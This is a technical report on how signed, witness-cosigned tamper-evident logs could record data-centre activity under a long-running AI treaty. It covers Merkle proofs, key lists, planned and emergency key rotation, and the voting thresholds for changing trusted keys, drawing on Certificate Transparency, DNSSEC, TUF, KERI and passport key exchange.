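# Rotating, Replacing and Handing Over Log Signing Keys Over the Life of an AI Treaty

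## How signed logs work and why a treaty outlives their keys

A tamper-evident log is a list of records that its custodian, the body that runs it, can extend but that nobody can alter or shorten without leaving a trace. Tampering shows up in the log's hash, a short number computed from all the records that changes if any of them changes. The custodian publishes this hash at intervals and signs it with a private key, the log key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the hash came from the custodian. Logs of this kind have protected website certificates for more than a decade.

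Researchers who study how to verify limits on AI development have proposed similar records for data centres, so that states that do not trust one another could later check what the chips had been doing. A treaty that relied on such records could outlast the keys used to sign them. Arms-control agreements can run for generations, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. A signing key is a secret whose security depends on the device that holds it, an algorithm and the people who guard it, and no party could count on all three for thirty years. The parties would have to replace keys repeatedly, sometimes in a hurry, while keeping the records signed with the earliest keys checkable.

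### A log of four records

Suppose a custodian logs four records from a data centre, r1 to r4: the start of a training job, its end, a change of code and a delivery of chips. The custodian needs a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. Most working logs use SHA-256, whose output is 32 bytes, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that give the same output. The custodian hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains:

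```
a = H(r1)    b = H(r2)    c = H(r3)    d = H(r4)
e = H(a, b)               f = H(c, d)
root = H(e, f)
```

This structure is a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, and the last hash is its root. As *VeriX-Anon* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced data processing, explains, the root commits to everything beneath it. If someone edits r3, then c changes, so f changes, so the root changes. (Real logs also put a different marker byte in front of records and in front of pairs, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

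An auditor who holds the root can check that r3 is in the log without seeing the other records. The custodian hands over r3 with two hashes, d and e. The auditor computes c from r3, then f from c and d, then H(e, f), and compares the result with the root. The two hashes form an inclusion proof. The proof's length grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about twenty hashes. *Right to History* (2026), a design for auditing AI agents, cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took only 3 KB.

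A consistency proof instead lets the auditor check, without reading any records, that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root when there were three records. That root was H(e, c), since r3 had no partner yet. The custodian now sends c, d and e. The auditor computes H(e, c) and checks it against the saved root, then computes H(e, H(c, d)) and checks it against the new one. Both can match only if the first three records are the same, in the same order, in both versions of the log.

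### What needs a key and what does not

Nothing described so far uses a key. Anyone who holds the right root can detect any later change to the records under it, even if every signing key has leaked, as long as the hash function remains secure. An auditor who writes down a root in the second year of a treaty can still use it to check those records in the thirtieth year.

However, the hashes cannot show that a root is genuine. Anyone can invent four records and compute a valid tree and proofs for them. Only a signature ties a root to the custodian, and anyone who obtains the log key can sign a false root.

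Custodians sign roots in a short text called a checkpoint, or a signed tree head. For the four-record log it might look like this:

```
ai-treaty-log-1
4
(root hash, 32 bytes written as 44 characters)

— ai-treaty-log-1 (signature)
```

The layout follows *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, an open specification. The first line gives the log's name (its "origin"), the second the number of records, and the third the root. Under the specification, a consistency proof must be able to connect any two checkpoints that a custodian signs. Software that reads a checkpoint ignores signatures from keys it does not recognise, so a checkpoint can also carry signatures from other parties and from a new log key beside the old one.

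A rule against signing conflicting checkpoints does not prevent a custodian from signing them. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes how a dishonest custodian, or a thief with the log key, can show different histories to different people. Two states could receive validly signed checkpoints for hour 5,000 with different roots, and neither would notice unless they compared them. The paper proposes that independent witnesses countersign each statement before anyone accepts it.

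### How a witness works

For logs, a witness has a narrow job. It checks that the log has only grown since it last looked, and then adds its own dated signature, a cosignature, to the checkpoint. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a companion specification, lays down the procedure. The custodian sends the new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that the witness cosigned, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness then takes these steps:

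1. It looks up the log's name, and refuses if it does not know the log.
2. It checks the log's signature against the public key or keys that it trusts for that name. If none of them fits, it refuses.
3. It compares the old size in the request with the size it has saved. If the custodian writes 3 and the witness remembers 2, the witness refuses and replies with its own figure.
4. It verifies the consistency proof. If the log has not grown at all, the two roots must be identical.
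5. It saves the new checkpoint before it answers.
6. It returns its cosignature, with the time.

In step 5, the witness has to compare the sizes and save the new checkpoint in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the witness can cosign the newer checkpoint but end up with the older one saved, which leaves out some of the records covered by the newer one.

Running a witness is inexpensive because it needs to keep only the latest checkpoint of each log. It never looks at the records and does not check whether they are true. A single cosignature seen by itself is also weaker evidence than it may seem that the log has only grown. In *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, a message to the Sigsum log project's mailing list, Möller suggested that an isolated cosignature is a claim only about the witness, namely that it has seen this state of the log and so has what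 it needs to notice a contradiction later. This matters most for a witness's first cosignature, when it has no earlier checkpoint to compare. Over thirty years there will be many first cosignatures as witnesses join and leave.

A verifier is anyone who checks a record or a checkpoint against the keys they trust. Each verifier has to decide how many cosignatures to require, a number called the quorum. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, any two groups of three share at least one member, so a custodian who wants to pass off two conflicting histories needs at least one witness to sign both. An honest witness will refuse, but one dishonest witness is enough if the custodian can steer two of the four honest ones towards each history. The fraud would then last until the honest witnesses compared what they had saved. With a quorum of four, any two groups share at least three members, so the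 custodian would need three dishonest witnesses. However, the log would stall whenever two witnesses were offline, which a quorum of three tolerates.

For a treaty, the limit on the number of witnesses would be how many institutions rival states both regard as independent. Computing power puts no real limit on it, since a prototype that Syta and colleagues built collected cosignatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds.

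A record, its inclusion proof, the checkpoint and a quorum of cosignatures together make a receipt, which a verifier can check without contacting the log. The receipt remains useful even if the custodian has gone out of business or stopped responding, as long as the verifier still knows which keys to trust.

### Certificate Transparency

Most practical experience with log keys comes from Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for web certificates. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given website. Attackers have broken into authorities such as DigiNotar and used false certificates to impersonate well-known sites. Certificate Transparency makes that hard to do in secret. A certificate goes to several public logs, and each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a signed promise to include the certificate.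 Website owners and researchers watch the logs for certificates that the sites' owners did not request.

Browsers enforce the system. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, the browser accepts a certificate that lasts up to 180 days only if it carries promises from two different logs, and a longer-lived one only if it carries promises from three. At least two of the logs must have different operators. The policy does not require witness cosignatures, which leaves a gap. According to Syta and colleagues, an attacker who obtained the keys of one certificate authority and any two logs could deceive chosen victims undetected. (They added cosigning to a Certificate Transparency log server with a 315-line change.) The system is also an imperfect guide to a treaty because a web certificate matters only for months. Once it has expired, hardly anyone needs to check the promises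 attached to it, while an inspector may want to check a treaty record decades after the custodian made it.

### What an AI agreement might log

The verification proposals of the past two years differ in what they would record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips. In one layer, security features built into the chips log traces of their activity. In another, network taps intercept the data that chips exchange. Some checks also require an operator to keep training data or users' prompts. The paper estimates that storing usage data for a month costs roughly 0.01 per cent as much as processing it. At the same prices, storing it for thirty years would cost about 7 per cent as much.

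*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system closer to a log in the sense used here. A device on every link between a data centre and the outside world hashes whatever passes through, and the inspecting side receives only the hashes, with timestamps. Later it can pick any hash and challenge the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, where software checks it. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would expose it with 96 per cent probability. But the operator must keep the data behind every hash for as long as the agreement requires, because the log preserves only a commitment to the data, and a hash proves very little once the data are gone.

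Signed logs could also cover code and paperwork. Scher (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours halting the development of superintelligence. One mechanism is mandatory recordkeeping, which would let inspectors see meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads on request. A possible variant is a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's software for later audit. Scher considers recordkeeping easier to accept than resident auditors but weaker as evidence.

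It is weaker partly because a log cannot show what nobody put into it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that if the audited party leaves out a forbidden action, its signed entries and their checkpoint are exactly what they would have been had the action never happened, and both still verify. The paper cites an experiment in which a hash-chained log kept by the same software that ran an AI agent flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents that involve AI agents, reduces the problem by recording at points an agent cannot avoid when it acts, such as model or tool calls, and by numbering the entries on each channel so that a missing one can be noticed. The numbering helps only on channels that somebody monitors. Everything that follows about keys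 therefore concerns whether a log's contents can be trusted, while its completeness depends on taps, seals and inspectors.

No agreement with such logs is in force. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and finds that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be present in enough chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection can often replace the missing technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty text with commentary, expects either continuous on-site monitoring or switched-off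 chips until remote methods mature.

Diplomacy is less advanced. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international AI treaty, but the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories by June 2026, and only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which lists no date of entry into force. The United States and China have so far only talked. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the dialogue in September, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carried the US treasury secretary's account of an understanding in November. The closest thing to shared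 technical groundwork may be *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors come from both countries and elsewhere. The paper calls for more research and testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements.

### One custodian, five witnesses, thirty years

From here on, this report uses one example, in which a single custodian runs a log of data-centre records under an AI treaty. Five witnesses, in different states or institutions, cosign the log's checkpoints, and verifiers require cosignatures from at least three of them. The custodian issues a checkpoint every hour for thirty years, which makes about 263,000 checkpoints and, if every witness cosigns each one, about 1.3 million cosignatures. These figures are illustrative, but existing technology can easily handle them.

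The keys are the weak part. Six are in use at any moment, one for the log and five for the witnesses. If each serves for three years, a thirty-year treaty will need sixty. Suppose each key in use has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in any given year. The chance of at least one theft during the treaty is then about 84 per cent. The 1 per cent is a guess, and real thefts may come in clusters, but even a rate of 0.1 per cent gives a chance of about one in six. A treaty of this length should plan for key theft as an ordinary event.

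Rotation, the planned replacement of one key by another, is the least disruptive key change, because nothing has gone wrong and the custodian can sign with both the old and new keys for a while. Verifiers still have to get the new key from a trusted, authenticated key list and keep the old key to check old checkpoints.

Theft is harder to deal with, because it casts doubt on signatures already made. The parties may not discover it until months later, and they then have to agree on a moment after which the key's signatures no longer count.

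A signature scheme can also fail even if nobody steals a key. If somebody learns to forge signatures under a scheme, every key that uses it becomes worthless, and the log and all five witnesses may well use the same one. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* already recommends that witnesses sign with ML-DSA-44, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

Finally, the custodian may leave, for example because a state withdraws from the treaty or an agency loses its funding. The log then stops even though its key is sound and its algorithm unbroken. Another body must continue the record in a successor log under a new key, perhaps without the old custodian's help. The hashes still establish what the log contained up to its last checkpoint, provided somebody else kept a copy of the records.

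## How the parties learn which keys are valid

A forger's signature verifies against the forger's own public key, so a verifier who sees an unfamiliar key on a checkpoint cannot tell from the signature alone whether the custodian has changed keys or someone has forged the checkpoint. The verifier has to look the key up in a key list, an authenticated list of the log and witness keys that the parties accept, with the dates for which each is valid. Anyone who can alter that list can make verifiers accept false checkpoints without stealing a log key.

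### What the list contains

In year 12 of the treaty, part of the list might look like this:

```
ai-treaty-keys    version 6    issued Jan Y12    expires Jan Y14

name              key     algorithm   valid from   valid to     status
ai-treaty-log-1   log-a   Ed25519     1 Jan Y1     31 Dec Y3    retired
ai-treaty-log-1   log-b   Ed25519     1 Jan Y4     31 Dec Y6    retired
ai-treaty-log-1   log-c   ML-DSA-44   1 Jan Y7     31 Dec Y9    retired
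ai-treaty-log-1   log-d   ML-DSA-44   1 Jan Y10    31 Dec Y12   active
witness-1         w1-c    ML-DSA-44   1 Jan Y7     14 May Y8    withdrawn
witness-1         w1-d    ML-DSA-44   15 May Y8    14 May Y11   retired
```

A real list would include each public key in full. The name ties a key to one job, so that nobody can use a witness's key to sign for the log. The list specifies the algorithm because an attacker might otherwise persuade a verifier to check a signature under a weaker scheme than the key's owner intended. Retired keys stay on the list permanently because verifiers still need them to check old checkpoints. The status distinguishes keys retired on schedule from keys the parties stopped trusting early, whose last signatures are suspect.

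The list also needs a version number, its own expiry date, and the list keys, which are the public keys of whoever may sign the next version. Suppose five institutions, A to E, hold one list key each.

No signature can authenticate the first copy of the list of valid keys, because the verifier does not yet have a key to check it with. Somebody has to deliver that copy by a route the verifier already trusts. The parties to a treaty could do this fairly easily by printing the hash of the first list in an annex and handing over the file when they sign, but keeping the list up to date afterwards is harder.

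### Old and new keys sign together

The Update Framework, an open specification for protecting software updates, has a key-replacement rule that would suit a treaty well. Its "root" file lists the keys that a client trusts for everything else. A client that holds version N of this file accepts version N+1 only if enough of the keys listed in each version have signed the new one. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, then version 2 must be signed by at least two of version 1's keys and three of its own. A signature from a key that appears in both versions can count toward both thresholds.

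The old keys' signatures show that the previous holders approved the change, and the new keys' signatures show that enough of the new holders have working keys. Without the new keys' signatures, the parties could install a list and later find that the new holders can't sign its replacement.

An attacker may not need to forge anything. In a rollback attack, the attacker gives a verifier an old list, perhaps one that still shows a stolen key as active. The framework defends against this by requiring the next root file to have exactly the next version number, so a client on version 5 rejects version 4. A freeze attack is simpler and requires no keys. Whoever controls the download site keeps serving the list the client already has and hides the newer one. The only limit on this attack is the list's expiry date, after which the client reports that something may be wrong.

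If someone steals fewer list keys than the threshold, the remaining holders can recover by signing a new version of the list that leaves out the stolen keys. A thief who steals enough keys to meet the threshold can write the next list. The specification's only remedy then is to replace the keys by some outside route, and it advises setting the threshold high enough to make such a theft extremely unlikely. For a treaty, the outside route would be the diplomatic channel that delivered the first list.

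### A device that missed six years

Suppose an inspector takes a checking device out of storage in March of year 12. The device last updated in year 6 and holds version 3 of the list. The parties have issued three versions since then, replacing some list keys each time and raising the threshold from three to four in version 5.

| Version | Issued | Expires | List keys | Threshold | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
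| 3 | Jan Y6 | Jan Y8 | A1 B1 C1 D1 E1 | 3 | already on the device |
| 4 | Jan Y8 | Jan Y10 | A2 B2 C1 D1 E1 | 3 | C1 D1 E1 |
| 5 | Jan Y10 | Jan Y12 | A2 B2 C2 D2 E1 | 4 | A2 B2 C2 E1 |
| 6 | Jan Y12 | Jan Y14 | A2 B2 C2 D2 E2 | 4 | A2 B2 C2 D2 |

If the device jumped straight to version 6, it would not recognise one of the four signatures. It has to go through the versions in order:

1. It loads version 4 and finds signatures from C1, D1 and E1. All three keys are in version 3, which requires three, and all three are in version 4, which also requires three. The device saves version 4. That version expired two years ago, but the device ignores expiry until it reaches the end of the chain.
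2. It loads version 5. A2, B2 and E1 are in version 4, which meets the old threshold of three. With C2 they make four keys from version 5, which meets the new one.
3. It loads version 6. The four signatures all come from keys in version 5 and in version 6, so both thresholds of four are met.
4. It looks for version 7 and finds none. Only now does it compare the expiry date with the clock. Version 6 runs until January of year 14, so the device accepts it.

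The inspector can now check checkpoints from both last week and year 2, and the device doesn't need a network connection to do so. Anyone can supply the three files on a memory card, because the signatures protect them however they are delivered. The framework requires the parties to keep every version of the list available. With a new list every two years, there will be about fifteen files over the life of the treaty.

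If somebody had left version 6 off the memory card, the device would have stopped at version 5, found that it expired in January and reported a possible freeze. The device can only give that warning reliably if its clock is right. After six years in storage its battery may be dead, and if the inspector relies on the host for the date, the host could have the clock set to year 11, when version 5 was still valid. The inspector should therefore bring the correct time as well as the lists.

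Old list keys are a more serious risk. Suppose that by year 11 a thief has collected A1, B1 and C1, which were replaced long ago. Up-to-date verifiers would ignore anything these keys signed, but the stored device still trusts version 3 and would accept a false version 4 with three signatures from version 3's keys. Holders should therefore destroy each private list key once they have replaced it, and an inspector with an old device should compare the hashes of the intermediate lists with copies kept elsewhere, for example at an embassy.

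### Waiting before trusting a new key

The internet's domain name system (DNS) has a rule that requires fewer signatures but a longer wait. DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers that turn a name such as example.com into a network address. Resolvers, the servers that check these signatures, start from a small set of trusted keys. *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007) describes how a resolver can update that set automatically, and the operators of the DNS root have since relied on this method to change the root's own key.

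One existing key is enough to introduce a new one, but the resolver must wait at least 30 days before trusting the new key. Suppose the owner has keys A and B, and a thief steals B and uses it to sign a key set that includes the thief's own key, C. Without a wait, the resolver would immediately trust C as much as A, and would still trust it after the owner revoked B. The wait gives the owner a month to act. If the resolver receives a validly signed key set without C during that time, it resets the timer for C. The timer also stops if the owner revokes every key whose signature introduced C.

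Revocation, by contrast, takes effect immediately and permanently, but only a key's own signature can revoke it, so the thief can revoke B but not A. The owner can recover as long as one trusted key remains safe. StJohns suggests keeping a standby key that resolvers already trust but that the owner never uses for routine signing, perhaps locked in a safe or split among several people. This is a good idea for a log custodian too, because the custodian would not have to choose between a long wait and a quick replacement after a theft.

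The method is weaker against an attacker who controls everything that one resolver receives, and who can therefore keep sending it key sets signed with B and hide the revocation for the whole 30 days. Publishers also need to wait more than 30 days before signing only with a new key, as Hardaker and Kumari (2017) calculated in *Security Considerations for RFC5011 Publishers*. Their timeline shows how an attacker who replays old answers can delay a resolver's acceptance of the new key. The resolver may then have no valid key until an administrator repairs it by hand.

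The rule hardly works for the stored inspection device. A resolver has to request the current keys at least every 15 days, and a device in storage sends no requests. If the owner has replaced all the keys saved on the device, it has no valid key left to verify the new ones.

Network operators who secure internet routing have a related scheme that handles such gaps, but slowly. Their system, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), certifies who holds which internet addresses. *A Profile for Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) Trust Anchor Keys (TAKs)* (Martinez, Michaelson and colleagues, 2024) specifies a signed notice in which the current key's operator names a successor key. The successor's own notice must name the current key as its predecessor. If the two notices agree, a verifier starts a 30-day timer and switches to the new key if nothing has changed when the timer runs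 out. A device that has missed three changes must go through this three times, which takes 90 days. Martinez and colleagues suggest that it may be better to send such a device an error so that its operator loads the current key by hand.

The wait is meant for testing, so that an operator can withdraw a successor key that does not work before anyone depends on it. The scheme does not protect against theft of the current key, because the thief could use that key to name any successor. The scheme's main purpose was to let operators move from one manufacturer's secure signing hardware to another's when the first does not allow private keys to leave the device. A treaty custodian would face the same problem, probably several times in thirty years, and might well have political reasons to change manufacturers.

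### How states exchange passport keys

States that distrust one another already exchange signing keys to check each other's passports. The chip in an electronic passport holds signed data, and the signature can be traced back to a national key that the issuing state controls. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets passport standards, describes the exchange in its *Guidance Document Migrating Country Signing Certification Authority (CSCA)* (2018). A state sends its first national key to other states through diplomatic channels. It then makes a new key pair every three to five years. To avoid repeating the diplomatic exchange, it issues a link certificate, which contains the new public key and a signature made with the old private key. It must give other states 90 days' notice and should leave the new key unused for the first two days so that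 they have time to receive it.

Link certificates form a chain much like the one in the worked case, except that each link depends on a single signature, made with the old key. If a state revokes that key, the link certificate becomes useless, and other states must find another way to confirm the new key. States usually revoke a key because they suspect it was stolen, which is also when they most need the chain to work.

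A master list is one state's signed collection of the foreign national keys that it trusts. Other states can download it from ICAO's directory and, if they trust the state that compiled it, use it instead of exchanging keys with every country separately. ICAO also publishes its own master list of the keys of the directory's members.

Receiving states still decide for themselves whether to trust a key. ICAO gives an example of a passport authority that grades foreign keys before passing them to its border officers. A key is green if a link certificate confirms it, if a known person at an embassy handed it over, or if two or more weaker checks agree, such as its presence in other states' master lists and a matching fingerprint on an official website. A key is amber if it came by a known route but there is nothing to compare it against, and officers get it with a warning. A key is red if it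 was downloaded from a public website with no other confirmation, and officers do not normally get it. An AI treaty could use almost the same grading when its own chain of lists breaks.

The passport system is the best evidence that rival governments can manage keys together over long periods. It is limited evidence for an AI treaty, however, because every state benefits when its citizens' passports are accepted abroad, while a state under inspection may benefit from confusion about keys.

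### Committing to the next key in advance

In every scheme described so far, someone who steals the current key may be able to choose the next one. Pre-rotation prevents this by fixing the next key in advance. The method comes from Trust Over IP's *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)*, a specification for identifiers that need no central authority.

In year 1 the custodian generates two key pairs, K1 and K2. It publishes K1's public key and H(K2), the hash of K2's public key, and locks K2 away. To rotate, the custodian reveals K2's public key, signs the change with K2 and publishes H(K3), the hash of the next public key. A verifier hashes K2's public key and compares the result with the hash from year 1. A thief who has K1 can sign false checkpoints but cannot rotate to a key of their own, because its hash will not match H(K2). The published hash can also cover a group of keys and, as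 the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Next Key Configuration Commitment* explains, the number of them that must sign.

Hashing also protects the key until rotation against attackers with quantum computers, which may one day be able to work out a private key from a public one. An attacker would need the public key to do this, and until rotation only its hash is public.

The scheme depends on the custodian keeping the unused key, K2, both secret and available. If a thief gets hold of K2 before its first use and publishes a rotation before the custodian does, verifiers will accept the thief's version and reject the genuine one. Trust Over IP's specification acknowledges that this loss of control may be irreversible. Losing K2 would be nearly as bad, because the custodian could no longer make a valid rotation. Using a group of reserve keys, and requiring a threshold number of them for a rotation,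 makes both problems less likely. The specification also allows a higher authority to endorse each rotation and help reverse a fraudulent one. Under a treaty, the holders of the list keys could take that role.

Keys stolen after they have gone out of use present a different danger, because a thief could use them to forge an alternative history. In KERI, independent observers keep the first version of each key change they receive and reject any later version that conflicts with it. This protects a verifier only if they can reach at least one observer that has the original, which an inspector with a six-year-old device and access only to the host's network cannot do. When two versions conflict, outsiders may also be unable to tell whether somebody stole the keys or their owner signed both versions.

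A treaty could combine these methods by using The Update Framework's rule for the list as a whole, putting the hash of each next log key in the list, and imposing a waiting period on additions. Verifiers would still need to be able to fetch and read new lists.

### Chrome's list and its uninvited readers

Google publishes a machine-readable list of the Certificate Transparency logs that Chrome accepts. The list changes often because operators replace their logs about every six months. Other companies' apps began to read it too, against Google's terms of use and mostly through software libraries. When Google first tried to retire an old format of the list, in early 2023, all the apps that depended on that format stopped working for several hours.

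An app is easy to fix only if its maker can update it. In January 2026 an employee of an Android device maker wrote to Google's public mailing list that the company had built a list-reading library into its devices' permanent memory in 2021 and had missed the notice that the list's format would be discontinued (方一格, 2026, *CT V2 log list issue, VERY URGENT*). The employee said that potentially millions of devices could fail when customers first switched them on, and that many were in warehouses, where they could not be updated. The company asked Google to copy newer logs into the old list. Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team refused, replying that Google had already postponed the deadline several times, and that each time another group of developers had discovered the problem and asked for more time.

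The company then asked Google to delete the list, because its devices would skip the check if they got a "not found" error. Google could not do that either, because other apps break when the list is missing. Nobody had agreed in advance how software should handle a missing key list.

Later that month, Google settled on a compromise, which DeBlasio (2026) announced in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*. Apps that rely on the list without permission now get a frozen copy, to which Google adds no new logs. According to Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists*, an app that reads the old format will find no usable logs for certificates that expire in 2027 or later, and one that reads the newer format will find none for certificates that expire in July 2027 or later.

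For apps that nobody can update, Google added two "mimic" logs to the frozen lists. Each is just a signing key whose private half Google has published. Anyone can use these keys to sign a promise that a certificate is in a log, and the old apps will accept it. This keeps the apps working, but Google acknowledges that any certificate can now pass their checks without appearing in a real log.

Google also scheduled deliberate breakages of up to four hours between July and November 2026 to alert developers it could not otherwise contact. In June a company asked Google to spare three logs during the tests, to protect what it said were millions of users. Google refused, partly because it could not verify the figure and partly because the identifiers in the request did not match the logs the company had named (方一格, 2026, *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements*). Google's later notice,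 *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, warned that all the affected apps would break before July 2027 unless their developers acted.

A treaty body would know better than Google did who reads its list, but it would face the same pressures. Inspection devices may sit in storage for years, and some will have software that nobody can change. The treaty should specify beforehand what a device does when its list is missing or out of date. The device should probably refuse new checkpoints but keep checking old ones. The parties should also be wary of any fix that only stops old devices from raising alarms, since a mimic key in an inspector's device would let the host forge whatever it liked. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, says that Chrome plans to publish another list, of the cosigners it recognises for a new kind of web certificate.

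### Who may change the list

Google can freeze its list because it is not accountable to anyone else for it. Under a treaty, whoever holds enough list keys can change the list, so the signing threshold is in effect a voting rule. The table compares three thresholds for the five holders. The last column assumes that each holder has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its key, independently of the others, and that the parties replace lost keys in a new list every two years.

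| Signatures required | Refusals that block a change | Chance that lost keys block all changes at some point in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 3 | about 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | about 6% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 1 | about 78% |

The 1 per cent is a guess, and good backups would lower it. Even so, unanimity looks like a poor choice. It gives every holder a veto, and if one key is accidentally lost, the parties can never replace it or change the list again, because every new list needs that key's signature.

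A simple majority has the opposite fault, because any three of the five holders can issue a list without the other two and then choose witnesses to suit themselves. Suppose two holders belong to one bloc, two to a rival bloc, and the fifth is neutral. With a threshold of three, either bloc can rewrite the list if it wins over the neutral holder. A threshold of four prevents this, because every valid list then needs at least one signature from each bloc. This is the arrangement rivals are most likely to accept, although either bloc can stop all changes if its two members act together.

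A veto becomes more damaging as the expiry date approaches. Expiry dates exist to expose freeze attacks, but they also let a bloc halt verification without breaking into anything. If the bloc refuses to sign the next list until the current one expires, verifiers would stop accepting new checkpoints. Longer expiry periods weaken this threat but give an attacker who withholds a list more time. One solution is to keep the old list in force, with a warning, if the holders announce that they have failed to agree, and to treat an expired list with no announcement as a possible attack. The announcement would need a lower threshold than a new list, perhaps two signatures, because otherwise the bloc could block the announcement too.

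Withdrawals should also be easier than additions. StJohns's rule that an owner can revoke its own key at once, without anyone else's consent, applies directly here, because a witness that suspects its key has been stolen should not have to wait for a rival's vote. Additions can wait for four signatures and a notice period, for which ICAO's 90 days is a reasonable model.

Routine changes to the list would take too long if each one required a treaty amendment. The parties could put the list in a technical annex with a simpler procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a procedure for technical changes to its annexes. A change recommended by its Executive Council takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. An objection sends the proposal to a full conference, so one party can delay a change but not block it. An AI treaty could handle planned rotations this way and reserve the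 full vote for changes to the list keys or the threshold.

Instead of sharing a common list, each party could publish its own, as states do with passports. No party could then veto another's list, but the lists would come to differ, as browsers' lists have. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* reports that two of the company DigiCert's new logs were usable in Chrome's list but missing from Apple's, so certificates relying on either log would not work on Apple devices. Under a treaty, if one state removed witness 4 from its list, a checkpoint with cosignatures from witnesses 2, 3 and 4 would meet the quorum of three everywhere except in that state.

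No voting rule can fully prevent this. As StJohns notes of DNSSEC, the owner of a key decides when to replace it, but whoever runs the verifying software decides whether to trust the replacement. A state that loses a vote can still instruct its inspectors to ignore a witness. The treaty can require the state to publish that decision with a date, so that when two states disagree about a checkpoint, they can tell whether the cause is a forged signature or a difference between their lists.

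## Planned rotation of log and witness keys

Once verifiers have a way to receive new key lists, the custodian and the witnesses can replace their keys on schedule. The main reason to do this is that a theft may go unnoticed. If somebody secretly copies the log key in year 10, the thief can sign false checkpoints for as long as verifiers accept new signatures from that key, which could be twenty years if the key has no end date.

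### Signing periods and checking periods

NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards institute, sets separate lifetimes for the private and public keys in a pair. The owner should sign with the private key for about one to three years at most and must then destroy it. The public key can remain in use for as long as people need to check the signatures. In the treaty example, the custodian signs with log-b from year 4 to year 6, but inspectors may still be using its public key in year 30.

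NIST calls these figures rough guides. They depend more on how well people guard the key than on the strength of the algorithm, since an intruder has more chances to reach the key in two years than in one. They also depend on staff turnover and the number of copies of the key. A custodian with sealed hardware and a stable staff could reasonably ask for a longer period than an agency whose administrators change every year.

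The longer checking period creates a problem because the public half of log-b will verify anything signed with the private half, including a checkpoint that a thief made yesterday. A verifier therefore needs to know when the signature was made, and cannot rely on the signer for the date. NIST mentions systems that attach an unforgeable timestamp to each message. The treaty log already has something similar, because every cosignature contains a date, although the checkpoint's own text does not. A verifier should accept an old checkpoint only if at least three witnesses dated their cosignatures within the log key's signing period, and if each witness key was within its own signing period on that date.

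Suppose a thief finds log-b in a forgotten backup in year 9 and uses it to sign a false history of year 5. An honest witness would refuse to cosign it, and any cosignature it did make would be dated year 9, after log-b's signing period had ended. To produce cosignatures dated year 5, the thief would also need three witness keys from that time. The witnesses should therefore destroy their old private keys as carefully as the custodian does. Ordinary deletion may not remove a key completely, and NIST warns that a key held in a device's memory for a long time can become "burned in".

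### Key as identity, name as identity

How the system identifies a log determines whether a custodian can replace its key. RFC 6962, the original specification for Certificate Transparency, identifies each log by the SHA-256 hash of its public key. Every promise to include a certificate contains that hash, and browsers use it to find the log on their list. If an operator changed the key, the hash would change too, and browsers would treat the log as a different one. An operator who wants to retire a key therefore has to retire the log and start another. This design also has the advantage of preventing anyone from quietly putting a new key on an existing log.

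The checkpoint format in the four-record example comes from C2SP, an open project that publishes cryptographic specifications. The format identifies a log by its name, so the log's signing keys can change while its tree keeps growing. Each signature begins with a four-byte identifier computed from the name and the public key, so software can select which key to try.

Identifying a log by name is more convenient when the log has to last thirty years, because one consistency proof can connect a checkpoint from year 2 with one from year 29. But it shifts trust from the key to the key list, so the voting thresholds for the list also protect the log's identity.

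### Replacing the log key

The signing period of log-d ends on 31 December of year 12, and the custodian wants to replace that key with log-e. In the part of the key list shown earlier, each log key's signing period begins the day after the previous one ends. Switching keys at midnight like this works only if every verifier already has the new list, so this time log-e's signing period begins three months early.

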